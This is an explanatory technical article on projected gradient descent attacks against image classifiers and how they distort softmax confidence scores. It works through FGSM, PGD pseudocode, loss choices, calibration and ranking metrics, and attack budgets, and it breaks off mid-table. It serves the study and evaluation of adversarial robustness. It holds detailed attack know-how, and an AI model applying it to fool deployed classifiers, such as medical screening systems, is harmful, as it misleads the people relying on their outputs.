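# Projected gradient descent attacks and the confidence scores of image classifiers

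## Classifiers, confidence scores and adversarial examples

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks, and most also return a confidence score between 0 and 1, which users read as a measure of how far to trust the label. A hospital might act on the label when the score is high and call a radiologist when it is low.

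This arrangement fails on adversarial examples, which are images that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. The usual way to make one is projected gradient descent (PGD). A program changes the image in many small steps that raise the classifier's error, and after each step it brings the image back to within a fixed distance of the original. A classifier with no special training against such attacks often gives the wrong label a higher score than it gave the right label before, so the hospital's rule would let the altered image through. This raises the question of whether the hospital could detect a successful attack from any number the system reports.

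### From pixels to a probability

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the size in the much-used CIFAR-10 benchmark (photographs in ten classes), is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. Researchers usually rescale them to run from 0 to 1. The network passes this list through its layers and ends with one raw score per class, the logit. A logit can be any real number. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1:

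p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Take an invented classifier with three classes and a photograph of a cat, before and after an attack.

| Class | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat (correct) | 4.0 | 0.844 | 2.0 | 0.047 |
| dog | 2.0 | 0.114 | 5.0 | 0.936 |
| fox | 1.0 | 0.042 | 1.0 | 0.017 |

The softmax confidence is the largest of the probabilities, which many papers call the maximum softmax probability (MSP). Here it rises from 0.844 for the right answer to 0.936 for the wrong one. The logit margin, the gap between the largest and second-largest logit, rises from 2.0 to 3.0. An unaltered photograph of a dog could produce the same three logits as the altered cat image, and then no formula applied to those logits alone could distinguish the two images.

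Softmax confidence also changes a lot when the logits change slightly. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute this to the fast-growing exponential in the formula. Doubling the three original logits to 8, 4 and 2 leaves the label as "cat" but raises the confidence from 0.844 to 0.980.

An attacker also needs the gradient of a loss with respect to the pixels. The loss measures how badly the network does on an image whose true label is known. A common choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the true class. For the cat, it is 0.17 before the attack and 3.07 after. In training, a program uses backpropagation to compute how the loss changes with each of the network's weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. The attacker keeps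 the weights fixed and uses backpropagation to compute how the loss changes with each pixel value. This gradient is a list of 3,072 slopes, one per pixel value.

If the slopes average 0.05 in size and the attacker may move each pixel value by 8/255 (about 0.031), changing one pixel value adds only about 0.0016 to the loss. Moving all 3,072 pixel values in the directions that increase the loss adds about 4.8, more than enough to raise the cat image's loss from 0.17 to 3.07. This estimate treats the loss as a straight line over the whole step, which is only approximately right. Random noise of the same size has no such effect because about half the contributions lower the loss and most of the total cancels. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) based their explanation of adversarial examples on this sum, which grows with the number of pixels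 even though the limit on each pixel stays fixed.

### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported the first adversarial examples for neural networks on images, and coined the term, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make the network output a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. They measured the change by its l2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found an altered image that people could hardly tell from the original. In one set of unrelated photographs, the network labelled every altered image "ostrich".

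Researchers had expected a network to give the same answer for an image and for others very close to it, and results with random noise seem to support this. When noise made handwritten digits hardly readable, the network still classified 51% of them correctly. The adversarial versions had roughly a sixteenth of that distortion, yet the network they targeted misclassified all of them. Many also fooled networks with different architectures or different training images, so the flaw was not specific to one training run.

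A year later Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the slow search with a single gradient step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). They also reported that networks misclassified adversarial examples with high confidence, so the attacks affected confidence scores as well as accuracy.

### What the attacker may know and do

Results about attacks mean little without a threat model, meaning a description of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask researchers to specify one.

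An attack usually aims for any wrong label (an untargeted attack) and sometimes for one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) lists competing definitions of success, among them that the prediction must change and that the prediction must differ from the original image's true label. These two definitions give different results for images that the classifier already got wrong. If a classifier labels 95 of 100 images correctly and an attack makes it mislabel 40 of those, one researcher can correctly report 45 errors in 100 images and another a success rate of 40 in 95.

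The attacker is usually assumed to have white-box access, meaning they have the model's weights and can compute its gradients. This assumption is generous to the attacker, but Carlini and colleagues defend it with Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of cryptography that a designer should not count on keeping the workings of a defence secret. White-box access also allows the strongest attacks, and therefore, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), gives the most accurate measure of how robust a defence is.

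The attacker's capability is the budget, ε: the most that any single pixel value may change. Every image x′ that satisfies

|x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

lies in the l-infinity ball around x, so called because the l-infinity norm of a list of changes is the largest single change in it. The altered image must also remain an image, with every value between 0 and 1. With ε = 8/255, a pixel value at brightness step 100 may end anywhere from 92 to 108, while one at step 250 may go down to 242 but up only to 255. The rule sets no limit on how many pixel values change, and in practice an attack uses nearly all of them.

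Goodfellow and colleagues argued for this norm from the precision of digital images. An 8-bit file stores 256 brightness steps and discards finer differences, so a classifier's answer should not change when every pixel value moves by less than one step. The argument does not cover the larger budgets used since. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give 8/255, or eight steps, as their example of a simple threat model.

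Convenience better explains why the norm remained in use. The norm limits each pixel value independently, so the best move against a linear function needs only the sign of each slope, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) derives. For the same reason, a program can bring an image back into the ball by clipping each value separately. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which made PGD the reference attack, took the ball as a natural starting point and left fuller notions of visual similarity to future research. A shared budget also lets different groups compare results.

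The l-infinity ball is a poor model of what people see, though. A picture shifted by one pixel looks the same, yet values along a sharp edge between black and white change by as much as 1.0, about 32 times the 8/255 budget. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) reports that small rotations and translations alone are enough to degrade accuracy significantly, and the ball excludes most of them. It also excludes stickers such as the printable patch that Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) designed in *Adversarial Patch*, which changes a small region completely and leaves the rest of the scene alone. With the patch on the table, a classifier labelled the photograph "toaster" with 99% confidence. Changes inside the ball can also be noticeable. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) remarked in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that the perturbations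 in recent work were usually large enough to see.

Gilmer and colleagues objected more broadly that hardly any real attacker is restricted to small, bounded changes. Someone streaming a pay-per-view boxing match can get past a copyright filter by cropping the picture, since the viewers won't mind. Carlini and colleagues concede that the threat model is very limited, but reply that a system which fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too, although success against bounded changes guarantees nothing further. That seems right, and it also applies to confidence scores. A score that misleads inside the ball has failed on a barely changed image, but even a score that is reliable there may still fail on the toaster sticker.

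### Three meanings of "confidence"

People ask a confidence score to do at least three different jobs, and an attack can spoil one without spoiling the others.

The first is to be a probability. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it this way: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. A classifier for which this holds at every level of confidence is calibrated. The usual summary of how far a classifier falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, sort the predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

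ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Suppose 60 of 100 predictions have an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90 (54 correct), and the other 40 have an average confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.60 (24 correct). The expected calibration error (ECE) is then 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) warn in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* that ECE values are hard to interpret once accuracy drops below 50%. If an attack makes every prediction wrong, accuracy is zero in every bin and ECE is just the average confidence. ECE can also be low when the confidence scores are misleading. Suppose a ten-class model under attack gets 10 of 100 images right, each with confidence 0.11, and the other 90 wrong, each with confidence 0.16. All 100 predictions fall in the bin from 0.1 to 0.2, where average confidence is 0.155 and accuracy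 is 0.10, so ECE is only 0.055 even though every wrong answer has a higher score than every right one.

That failure concerns the second job, which is to rank predictions so that the trustworthy ones come first. Only the order of the scores matters for this. The standard measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Here it equals the probability that a random correct prediction scores above a random wrong one, with ties counting half. Random ranking gives 0.5 on average. Suppose three correct predictions score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and two wrong ones score 0.70 and 0.50. The correct prediction scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. If an attack raises the two wrong scores to 0.99 and 0.92, the correct prediction scores higher in only one pair, and the AUROC falls to 0.17. An AUROC below 0.5 means that wrong predictions tend to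 score higher than correct ones. In this example, a user who keeps only the highest-scoring predictions will get a larger share of errors than one who picks at random.

A score can rank correct answers above wrong ones well and still be poorly calibrated. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, Hendrycks and Gimpel found that softmax confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.93, although the wrong answers had an average confidence of 80%. Improving calibration does not necessarily improve the ranking. The common method, temperature scaling, divides all logits by one number chosen on held-out data, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that it leaves accuracy unchanged. With two classes it also preserves the ranking by softmax confidence, but with three or more it can change that ranking, although it is often said not to. For example, an image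 with logits 2, 0 and 0 ranks above one with logits 1, 0 and −10 (0.79 against 0.73), and dividing the logits by two reverses their order (0.58 against 0.62).

The third task is to flag abnormal inputs, whatever label they get. Hendrycks and Gimpel rightly treated this as a separate problem from detecting wrong answers, since an attacked image can keep its correct label and an untouched photograph can get a wrong one. They fed random noise to a digit classifier and got an average confidence of 91%. Real digits mostly scored higher, so the scores separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 0.90. Because the two problems differ, any report of an AUROC needs to specify which two groups it compares. AUROC also doesn't account for how common attacks are. If one image in 1,000 is adversarial, a detector that catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of clean images produces about eleven false alarms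 for each attack it catches.

Reversed rankings also occur in real experiments. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, compared clean images with PGD-attacked ones at a budget of only 2/255 and measured an AUROC of 0.37 for softmax confidence. In a random pair of one clean and one attacked image, the attacked image therefore has the higher confidence about 63% of the time. A defender could reverse the rule and distrust high scores, which would raise the AUROC to 0.63. But that rule would reject the clean images on which the classifier does best, and an attacker who learned of it could aim for a wrong answer with lower confidence.

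## Building a PGD attack step by step

An attacker with white-box access has an image x with true label y and can compute the network's loss L for any altered image x + δ, where δ lists the change to each pixel value. The attack is a search for the δ that gives

the largest L(x + δ, y), subject to −ε ≤ δ_i ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x_i + δ_i ≤ 1 for every pixel value i.

For each pixel value, the two limits combine into one allowed interval, from max(0, x_i − ε) to min(1, x_i + ε). An attack can easily stay inside these intervals, but the largest loss is hard to find because a neural network's loss has many separate peaks inside the ball. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) note in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* that checking a whole ball for a wrong label is generally intractable. An attack can therefore give only an upper bound on a classifier's robustness,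 because a better attack may succeed on images where it fails.

The attacker wants a wrong label, but the predicted label doesn't change gradually with the input, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide the attack. PGD therefore uses the gradient of a substitute loss, usually cross-entropy. The choice of loss affects confidence scores more than accuracy.

### The best single step

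Suppose for a moment that the loss is a linear function of the pixel values, with slopes g_i. Adding δ then changes the loss by exactly Σ g_i δ_i. Each term contains only one pixel value, so the attacker can maximise the terms one at a time. If g_i is positive, the best choice is δ_i = +ε, and if g_i is negative, it is δ_i = −ε. Either way the term adds ε|g_i|, so

best δ = ε · sign(g), with a total gain of ε · Σ |g_i|.

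The l-infinity ball is a box, and the best point is one of its corners. A pixel value with a tiny slope moves as far as one with a steep slope, because this norm limits only the largest change. Changing the pixel values in proportion to their slopes would move some of them less than the norm allows. With slopes of 4, −2 and 3 and ε = 0.1, the sign step gains 0.1 × (4 + 2 + 3) = 0.9. A step along the gradient, scaled so that its largest entry is 0.1, would be (0.1, −0.05, 0.075) and gain only 0.725.

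FGSM applies this rule to a neural network as if its loss were linear over the whole ball:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇_x L(x, y))

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs one pass of backpropagation. For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, the step is optimal because the loss always rises as one linear score falls. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

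In a deep network, the slopes change on the way to the corner. Most image classifiers contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is piecewise linear, and its slopes change whenever a unit switches on or off. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) counted these switches in a small CIFAR-10 network. An FGSM step of 8/255 switched 7.73% of the ReLUs. It also changed which input was selected in 20.60% of the max-pooling units, which pass on only the largest value in a small window.

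*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that FGSM directions cross more of these linear pieces than random directions do, and concludes that this falsifies Goodfellow's linear explanation of adversarial examples. That conclusion seems too strong, because a logit's slope can change slightly at many points along a line while the logit still changes almost linearly overall. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner found this near-linear change in the target class's logit when they followed the straight line from an image to its adversarial version. An attacker only needs to know that slopes measured at the original image are a good guide nearby and a worse one further out.

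Results on ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs, show the problem with relying on gradients too far from the original image. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) ran FGSM on 50,000 ImageNet images at budgets from 2/255 to 128/255. The smallest budget halved the classifier's accuracy, which then stayed about the same up to 32/255. Accuracy approached zero only near 128/255, where the noise had made the pictures unrecognisable to people too.

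### From one step to many

Kurakin and colleagues' remedy, the basic iterative method, takes small steps and measures the slopes again after each one:

x′_(t+1) = clip( x′_t + α · sign(∇L(x′_t, y)) ), starting from x′_0 = x

Here α is the step size, and "clip" moves any pixel value outside its allowed interval to the nearer end. They used α = 1/255 and ran slightly more steps than an image needs to reach the edge of the ball, for example ten steps at a budget of 8/255. At budgets below about 48/255, this attack fooled the classifier more often than FGSM did, and its changes left the content of the pictures intact.

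Clipping is the "projection" in projected gradient descent because it replaces a point outside the allowed region with the nearest point in it. The clip has to apply to the total change from the original image. Carlini and Wagner's formula for the same method instead clips each step separately, which has no effect when α is below ε. If a program followed the formula literally, the image would leave the allowed region after a few steps.

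Mądry and colleagues recognised the basic iterative method as a form of projected gradient descent, a standard optimisation technique, and named the attack after it. The name says "descent" because optimisers minimise by convention, and raising L is the same as lowering −L. They also started each run at a uniformly random point of the ball instead of at the original image. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) gives the usual reason, which is that a random start lets the search explore more of the ball, and this helps especially against models trained for robustness. Mądry and colleagues kept the sign step because, they explain, it makes the step size easier to choose. Every pixel value moves by exactly α, however steep or flat the loss is.

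The complete attack fits in a few lines:

```
PGD(model, x, y, ε, α, steps, restarts):
    low  = max(0, x − ε)               # per pixel value
    high = min(1, x + ε)
    best = x
    repeat restarts times:
        x' = clip(x + random values in [−ε, ε], low, high)
        best = better(best, x')
        repeat steps times:
            g  = gradient of loss(model(x'), y) with respect to x'
            x' = clip(x' + α · sign(g), low, high)
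            best = better(best, x')
    return best

better(u, v):
    if the model misclassifies only one of them, return that one
    otherwise return the one with the higher loss
```

Some implementations return the image from the last step rather than the best one found, which is risky with a fixed step size. Doldo and colleagues observed that when PGD fails on an image, it often ends in a cycle on the boundary of the ball. If the peak of the loss lies just outside the ball, the gradient can point left at one boundary point and right at the next. The image then jumps between these two points for the rest of the run and may end on the worse one.

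Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, keep the point with the highest loss, but with three or more classes that point may be correctly classified even when the attack has already found a misclassified one. Suppose one step gives the true class a probability of 0.40 and a rival 0.50, so the label is wrong and the loss is 0.92. A later step gives the true class 0.35 and its two rivals 0.33 and 0.32, which raises the loss to 1.05 but makes the label right again. A program that compares only the losses would discard the successful attack, so the pseudocode checks the label first when deciding whether a point is better.

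Units are another source of mistakes. Many classifiers expect pixel values that have been shifted and divided by their standard deviation, and some researchers, including Doldo and colleagues, measure ε on this rescaled input. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a budget of 8/255 in rescaled units allows a change of only 2/255 in the original pixel values. Treating the rescaling as the first layer of the model keeps both ε and the 0-to-1 limit on the original scale.

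### A three-pixel example

Take an invented image with three pixel values, (a, b, c) = (0.5, 0.4, 0.6), and a classifier with two classes. The true class's logit exceeds the other one by

4a − 2b + 3c − 2 = 2.0 − 0.8 + 1.8 − 2 = 1.0

so the logit margin is 1.0, and the label flips once this expression falls below zero. The budget is ε = 0.1, the step size is α = 0.06, and the random start happens to be δ = (0.06, −0.08, 0.02).

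Cross-entropy rises as the expression falls, so the sign of the loss gradient is (−1, +1, −1) for every image. Each step therefore lowers a and c by 0.06 and raises b by 0.06.

| Stage | δ | True logit minus other | Probability of true class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | (0, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Random start | (0.06, −0.08, 0.02) | 1.46 | 0.81 |
| After step 1 | (0, −0.02, −0.04) | 0.92 | 0.72 |
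| After step 2 | (−0.06, 0.04, −0.10) | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| Step 3, before clipping | (−0.12, 0.10, −0.16) | −0.16 | 0.46 |
| Step 3, after clipping | (−0.10, 0.10, −0.10) | 0.10 | 0.52 |

The random start raised the margin, and most of the first step went to undoing that increase. Each full step lowers the margin by 0.06 × 9 = 0.54. The third step would have flipped the label, but it moved the first and third pixel values outside the ball, and clipping them brought the margin back up to 0.10. Without clipping, an implementation would report a success that the budget does not allow. The second limit has no effect here because the final image (0.4, 0.5, 0.5) lies well inside the range from 0 to 1.

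A fourth step would clip back to the same corner, so the attack has finished without flipping the label. Because this classifier is linear, we can also prove that no other point in the ball flips it. The margin can fall by at most ε × (4 + 2 + 3) = 0.9 inside the ball, and flipping the label takes a drop of more than 1.0. FGSM would have reached the same corner from the original image in one step. With a deep network, a failed PGD attack doesn't prove that every point in the ball keeps its label, and a single FGSM step may not reach the point with the lowest margin.

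### Repeated restarts and the first-order adversary

Since each run starts at a random point, an attacker can repeat the attack and keep the best result. Mądry and colleagues used repeated runs to explore the shape of the loss. They attacked both standard and adversarially trained models, running PGD from 100,000 random starts for each of five MNIST images (handwritten digits) and five CIFAR-10 images until the loss levelled off. For any one image and model, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers.

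However, the runs ended about as far apart as random points in the ball, and in nearly perpendicular directions. The loss dipped between two end points but stayed well above its value at a random point. So the ball around an image seems to contain a great many separate peaks of similar height, and it hardly matters which one a run reaches.

Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this that an attacker who uses only gradients of the loss, a "first-order adversary", will not find much higher peaks than PGD does. If so, a network that withstands PGD should withstand every first-order attack. They acknowledged that much higher, isolated peaks might exist, but argued that gradient methods would rarely find them.

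The restart evidence supports this fairly well for cross-entropy on the networks they tested, although ten images is a small sample. Peaks of similar height can still lie on different sides of the decision boundary. On their adversarially trained MNIST model, with ε = 0.3 and 40 steps, one run left 93.2% of the images correctly classified, while the best of 20 runs left 90.4%, so nearly 3% of the images were misclassified only with the additional runs. The restart experiment also compared peaks of only one loss. The conjecture covers attackers who use gradients of a different loss, since they are still first-order adversaries, and that part of it turned out to be weaker.

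### The choice of loss

To see what cross-entropy does during an attack, write it in terms of the logits z:

L = −z_y + ln Σ_j exp(z_j)

The derivative of the second term with respect to any logit z_k is exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which is the softmax probability p_k. The first term contributes −1 for the true class and nothing for the others. So

∂L/∂z_k = p_k − 1 for the true class, and p_k for every other class.

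In vector form, this is p minus the one-hot true label, which is 1 at the true class and 0 elsewhere. The gradient with respect to the pixels is a weighted sum of the logits' pixel gradients, where each logit's weight is its entry in this difference.

The weight on the true class is −(1 − p_y), the negative of the total probability on the wrong classes. When p_y is close to 1, all the weights are close to zero. Once the label has flipped and p_y is small, the weight on the true class approaches −1. The cross-entropy gradient is therefore weakest at the start of an attack and strongest after the attack has succeeded.

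The weak start is a problem only because computers round numbers. In exact arithmetic it would be harmless, since the sign step discards the gradient's overall size. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, p_y rounds to exactly 1 at a logit margin of about 17 if there is one strong rival. The true class then drops out of the gradient, which follows only the rival logits. At margins around 100, the rivals' probabilities also round to zero, so the gradient becomes zero and the attack has no direction to follow.

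Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a published CIFAR-10 defence. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD achieved little. After they divided all logits by a constant, as temperature scaling does, the same attack sharply reduced the measured robustness, even though this division cannot make a classifier less robust.

Standard models have a milder form of the problem. Lee and Chandrakasan found that many images on which attacks such as FGSM failed had a loss below 10⁻⁸. For these images, they used a loss that targets the second most likely class instead. For one small CIFAR-10 network at ε = 4/255, this lowered the accuracy under FGSM from 28.66% to 9.93% and under PGD from 6.26% to 0.10%. They gave ordinary PGD the same number of attempts, so the gain did not come from extra runs. The effect was smaller in a network trained with weight decay, which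 penalizes large weights. This fits the explanation, since large weights inflate the logits.

Besides untargeted cross-entropy, three other objectives are in common use. Targeted cross-entropy raises the probability of one chosen wrong class t, which is the same as maximising ln p_t. The logit-margin loss, often called the CW loss after Carlini and Wagner, is the largest wrong logit minus the true one:

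max_(i≠y) z_i − z_y

The margin loss is the largest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit, so it is positive exactly when the classifier's label is wrong. Croce and Hein's difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss divides this margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, so rescaling the logits doesn't change the loss.

The cat photograph from the earlier example shows how the objectives differ. Its logits for cat, dog and fox were (4, 2, 1) before the attack and (2, 5, 1) after it. The slopes are the derivatives of each objective with respect to those three logits.

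| Objective | Value before | Slopes before (cat, dog, fox) | Value after | Slopes after (cat, dog, fox) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted cross-entropy | 0.17 | −0.16, 0.11, 0.04 | 3.07 | −0.95, 0.94, 0.02 |
| Targeted at dog (ln p_dog) | −2.17 | −0.84, 0.89, −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.05, 0.06, −0.02 |
| Logit margin | −2.00 | −1, 1, 0 | 3.00 | −1, 1, 0 |
| DLR | −0.67 | −0.11, 0.33, −0.22 | 0.75 | −0.25, 0.06, 0.19 |

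Untargeted cross-entropy divides its upward push among the wrong classes in proportion to their current probabilities. Before the attack, dog receives 73% of the push and fox 27%, but afterwards dog receives 98%. An early lead for one wrong class tends to grow, which is the main reason the attack usually ends with a confident wrong answer.

A high cross-entropy loss does not require a confident wrong prediction, however. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020) explain in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* that maximising cross-entropy minimises the confidence in the true class. Doldo and colleagues write that cross-entropy is highest when the model predicts any incorrect label with maximal confidence, but this is only one way to reach a high loss. A ten-class model that gives the true class 0.001 and each other class 0.111 has a loss of 6.9 and a softmax confidence of only 0.111. When Stutz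 and colleagues wanted confident errors, they changed the objective to the highest probability among the wrong classes.

Targeted cross-entropy avoids the weak start because its slopes are large while the target is unlikely and shrink as the target becomes certain. It also lets the attacker choose the kind of mistake. Kurakin and colleagues found that untargeted attacks on ImageNet could produce uninteresting errors, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another, so they targeted the class with the lowest predicted probability instead. Untargeted attacks tend to end in a few neighbouring classes. Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, attacked 19 CIFAR-10 models trained for robustness, and on average 243 of about 1,000 cat images were misclassified as dogs and 8 as cars. Targeting every wrong class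 in turn usually finds more errors, but it requires more computation as the number of classes grows.

The slopes of the logit-margin loss do not shrink towards zero, before or after the flip. Carlini and Wagner preferred this loss after comparing seven objectives. On MNIST with projected descent, their average case needed an l2 change of 3.41 with the margin loss and 4.11 with cross-entropy. Part of their explanation was that they minimised a weighted sum of the distance and the loss, and no single weight suited cross-entropy throughout a run. That part does not apply to PGD, which has a fixed budget and no such weight.

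For DLR, the last column of the table matters most. Once the label has flipped, the loss mostly lowers the cat logit and raises the fox logit, and it hardly raises the dog logit. DLR also ignores the scale of the logits, so its value is 0.75 for both (2, 5, 1) and (0.2, 0.5, 0.1), although the softmax confidence is 0.94 for the first and 0.41 for the second. Croce and Hein intended this because they wanted to count errors, but it makes DLR a poor choice for finding out how confident the errors can become.

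Mądry and colleagues saw little difference between losses in how many errors PGD found on their own adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model. Accuracy was 45.8% under 20 steps with cross-entropy and 46.8% under 30 steps with the margin loss. Croce and Hein found a larger gap in a larger comparison, on models trained for l-infinity robustness. Their strongest fixed-step version of PGD left an average accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy, 50.42% with the margin loss and 50.47% with DLR.

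Schwinn and colleagues' results suggest that such gaps arise when a model's logits are very large or very close to zero. They attacked their 19 models with APGD, a variant of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and changed only the loss. On 16 of the models, the three losses gave accuracies within four percentage points of one another, and on four of those cross-entropy was the strongest. The large gaps occurred on the other three. One had very large logits, and its accuracy was 19.12% under cross-entropy and 0.05% under DLR. The other two had logits so close to zero that the loss barely changed from step to step. On one of these, accuracy was 52.33% under cross-entropy, 47.78% under the margin loss and 21.33% under DLR. An attacker who doesn't know how a model scales its logits should therefore try more than one loss.

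### Attacks that stop at the boundary

A different family of attacks looks for the smallest change that flips the label. DeepFool, as Carlini and Wagner describe it, treats the network as linear, steps towards the nearest decision boundary, and repeats this until the label changes. The fast adaptive boundary attack in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples* also searches for the smallest successful change, so it ends close to the boundary.

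At the boundary, the right and the wrong class have equal logits, so the confidence is low. If the cat's logits moved in a straight line from (4, 2, 1) to (2, 5, 1), cat and dog would tie at 3.2, with fox at 1, and the softmax confidence would be 0.47. The confidence was 0.84 for cat at the start and rises to 0.94 for dog if the attack continues to the end of the line. A boundary attack and PGD can therefore fool the same classifier on the same image but produce very different confidence scores.

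Some attacks let the user set how far past the boundary to go. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents a software library of attacks, gives Carlini and Wagner's untargeted objective as

max( z_y − max_(i≠y) z_i + κ, 0 )

which the attacker minimises. It reaches zero, and stops contributing any gradient, once some wrong logit exceeds the true one by κ. With κ = 0 a tie is enough. With κ = 5 the wrong class must be at least e⁵, or about 148, times as probable as the true one. Mądry and colleagues tried this loss on their MNIST model both in its plain form and with κ = 50, and measured accuracies of 94.0% and 93.9%. An accuracy figure says almost nothing about which setting a researcher used.

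Iterative attacks have the same ambiguity. Kurakin and colleagues ran a set number of steps, but *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) describes their method as stopping at the first misclassified image. Doldo and colleagues report that the PGD implementations in three common libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox) always run every step without checking for success. Their faster version stops as soon as the predicted label changes. On a standard ImageNet model with ε = 4/255 and steps of 1/255, half of the images needed at most three steps.

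Stopping the attack as soon as the image crosses the decision boundary saves a lot of computation. It changes the measured confidence but not the measured accuracy, since the image counts as an error either way. A confidence threshold tested only against attacks that stop early may catch most of them, yet fail against the same attack run for ten more steps.

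## Choosing the severity and checking the attack's strength

The accuracy measured under attack depends on the budget ε, which fixes the set of images the attacker may choose from, and on how thoroughly the attack searches that set. The thoroughness depends on the number of steps, the step size, the number of restarts and the loss. Increasing ε can only lower the classifier's true worst-case accuracy or leave it unchanged, because the larger set contains the smaller one. A more thorough search does not change the true worst-case accuracy, but it brings the measured accuracy closer to it.

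An attack with too few steps can greatly overstate a classifier's accuracy under attack. *Strength in Numbers* (Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) reports attacks on several CIFAR-10 classifiers at a fixed budget of 8/255. A pair of standard networks with averaged predictions kept 38% accuracy after 20 steps of PGD but only 2% after 500, while a single adversarially trained network went from 45% to 44%. Stopping at 20 steps would have made the two systems look nearly equal. The update rule also mattered. These runs used the Adam optimiser to compute each step, whereas 500 ordinary sign steps left the pair at 13%.

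### The customary budgets

Most researchers use 0.3 for MNIST, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 4/255 for ImageNet. Mądry and colleagues trained and tested their models at 0.3 and 8/255, and later groups kept these values, which makes their results comparable. Doldo and colleagues took 8/255 and 4/255 from RobustBench, a public benchmark of models trained for robustness. Some CIFAR-10 papers use 0.031, which is slightly less than 8/255.

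The MNIST budget is about 76 brightness steps, nearly ten times the CIFAR-10 budget. A budget this large is workable because the digits are almost pure black and white. A pixel value of 0 can rise only to 0.3 and a value of 1 can fall only to 0.7, so a cutoff at 0.5 would recover the original digit. Changing pixel values by 0.3 would wipe out much of the detail in a photograph.

These budgets suit adversarially trained models. Grefenstette and colleagues' single standard network kept only 4% accuracy after 500 steps at 8/255, so a test that starts there would miss most of the decline. Most of the budgets tested on a standard model should be 2/255 or less, while the series for an adversarially trained model should continue past 8/255. Budgets below 1/255 work only if the attacked images stay in memory, because an 8-bit file can't store a fraction of a brightness step.

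### A severity ladder that changes only ε

A severity ladder is a series of attacks on the same images at increasing budgets ε. To attribute a change in accuracy or confidence to ε, the experimenter has to keep the number of steps, the number of restarts and the loss the same at every level. The step size should stay a fixed fraction of ε. A step of 2/255 covers an eighth of the ball's width when ε = 8/255, but when ε = 1/255 it is large enough to move every pixel value from one end of its allowed interval to the other.

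In *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested models that answer questions about images. Their five severity levels for PGD instead raise ε, the step size and the number of steps together. The table compares their scale with a ladder that has the same budgets. Budgets and step sizes are in 255ths.

| Level | ε | Step size (Xu and colleagues) | Steps (Xu and colleagues) | Step size (ε-only ladder) | Steps (ε-only ladder) |
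|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 100 | 0.25 | 200 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 200 | 0.5 | 200 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.8 | 300 | 1.0 | 200 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.0 | 400 | 1.5 | 200 |
| 5 | 8 | 1.2 | 500 | 2.0 | 200 |

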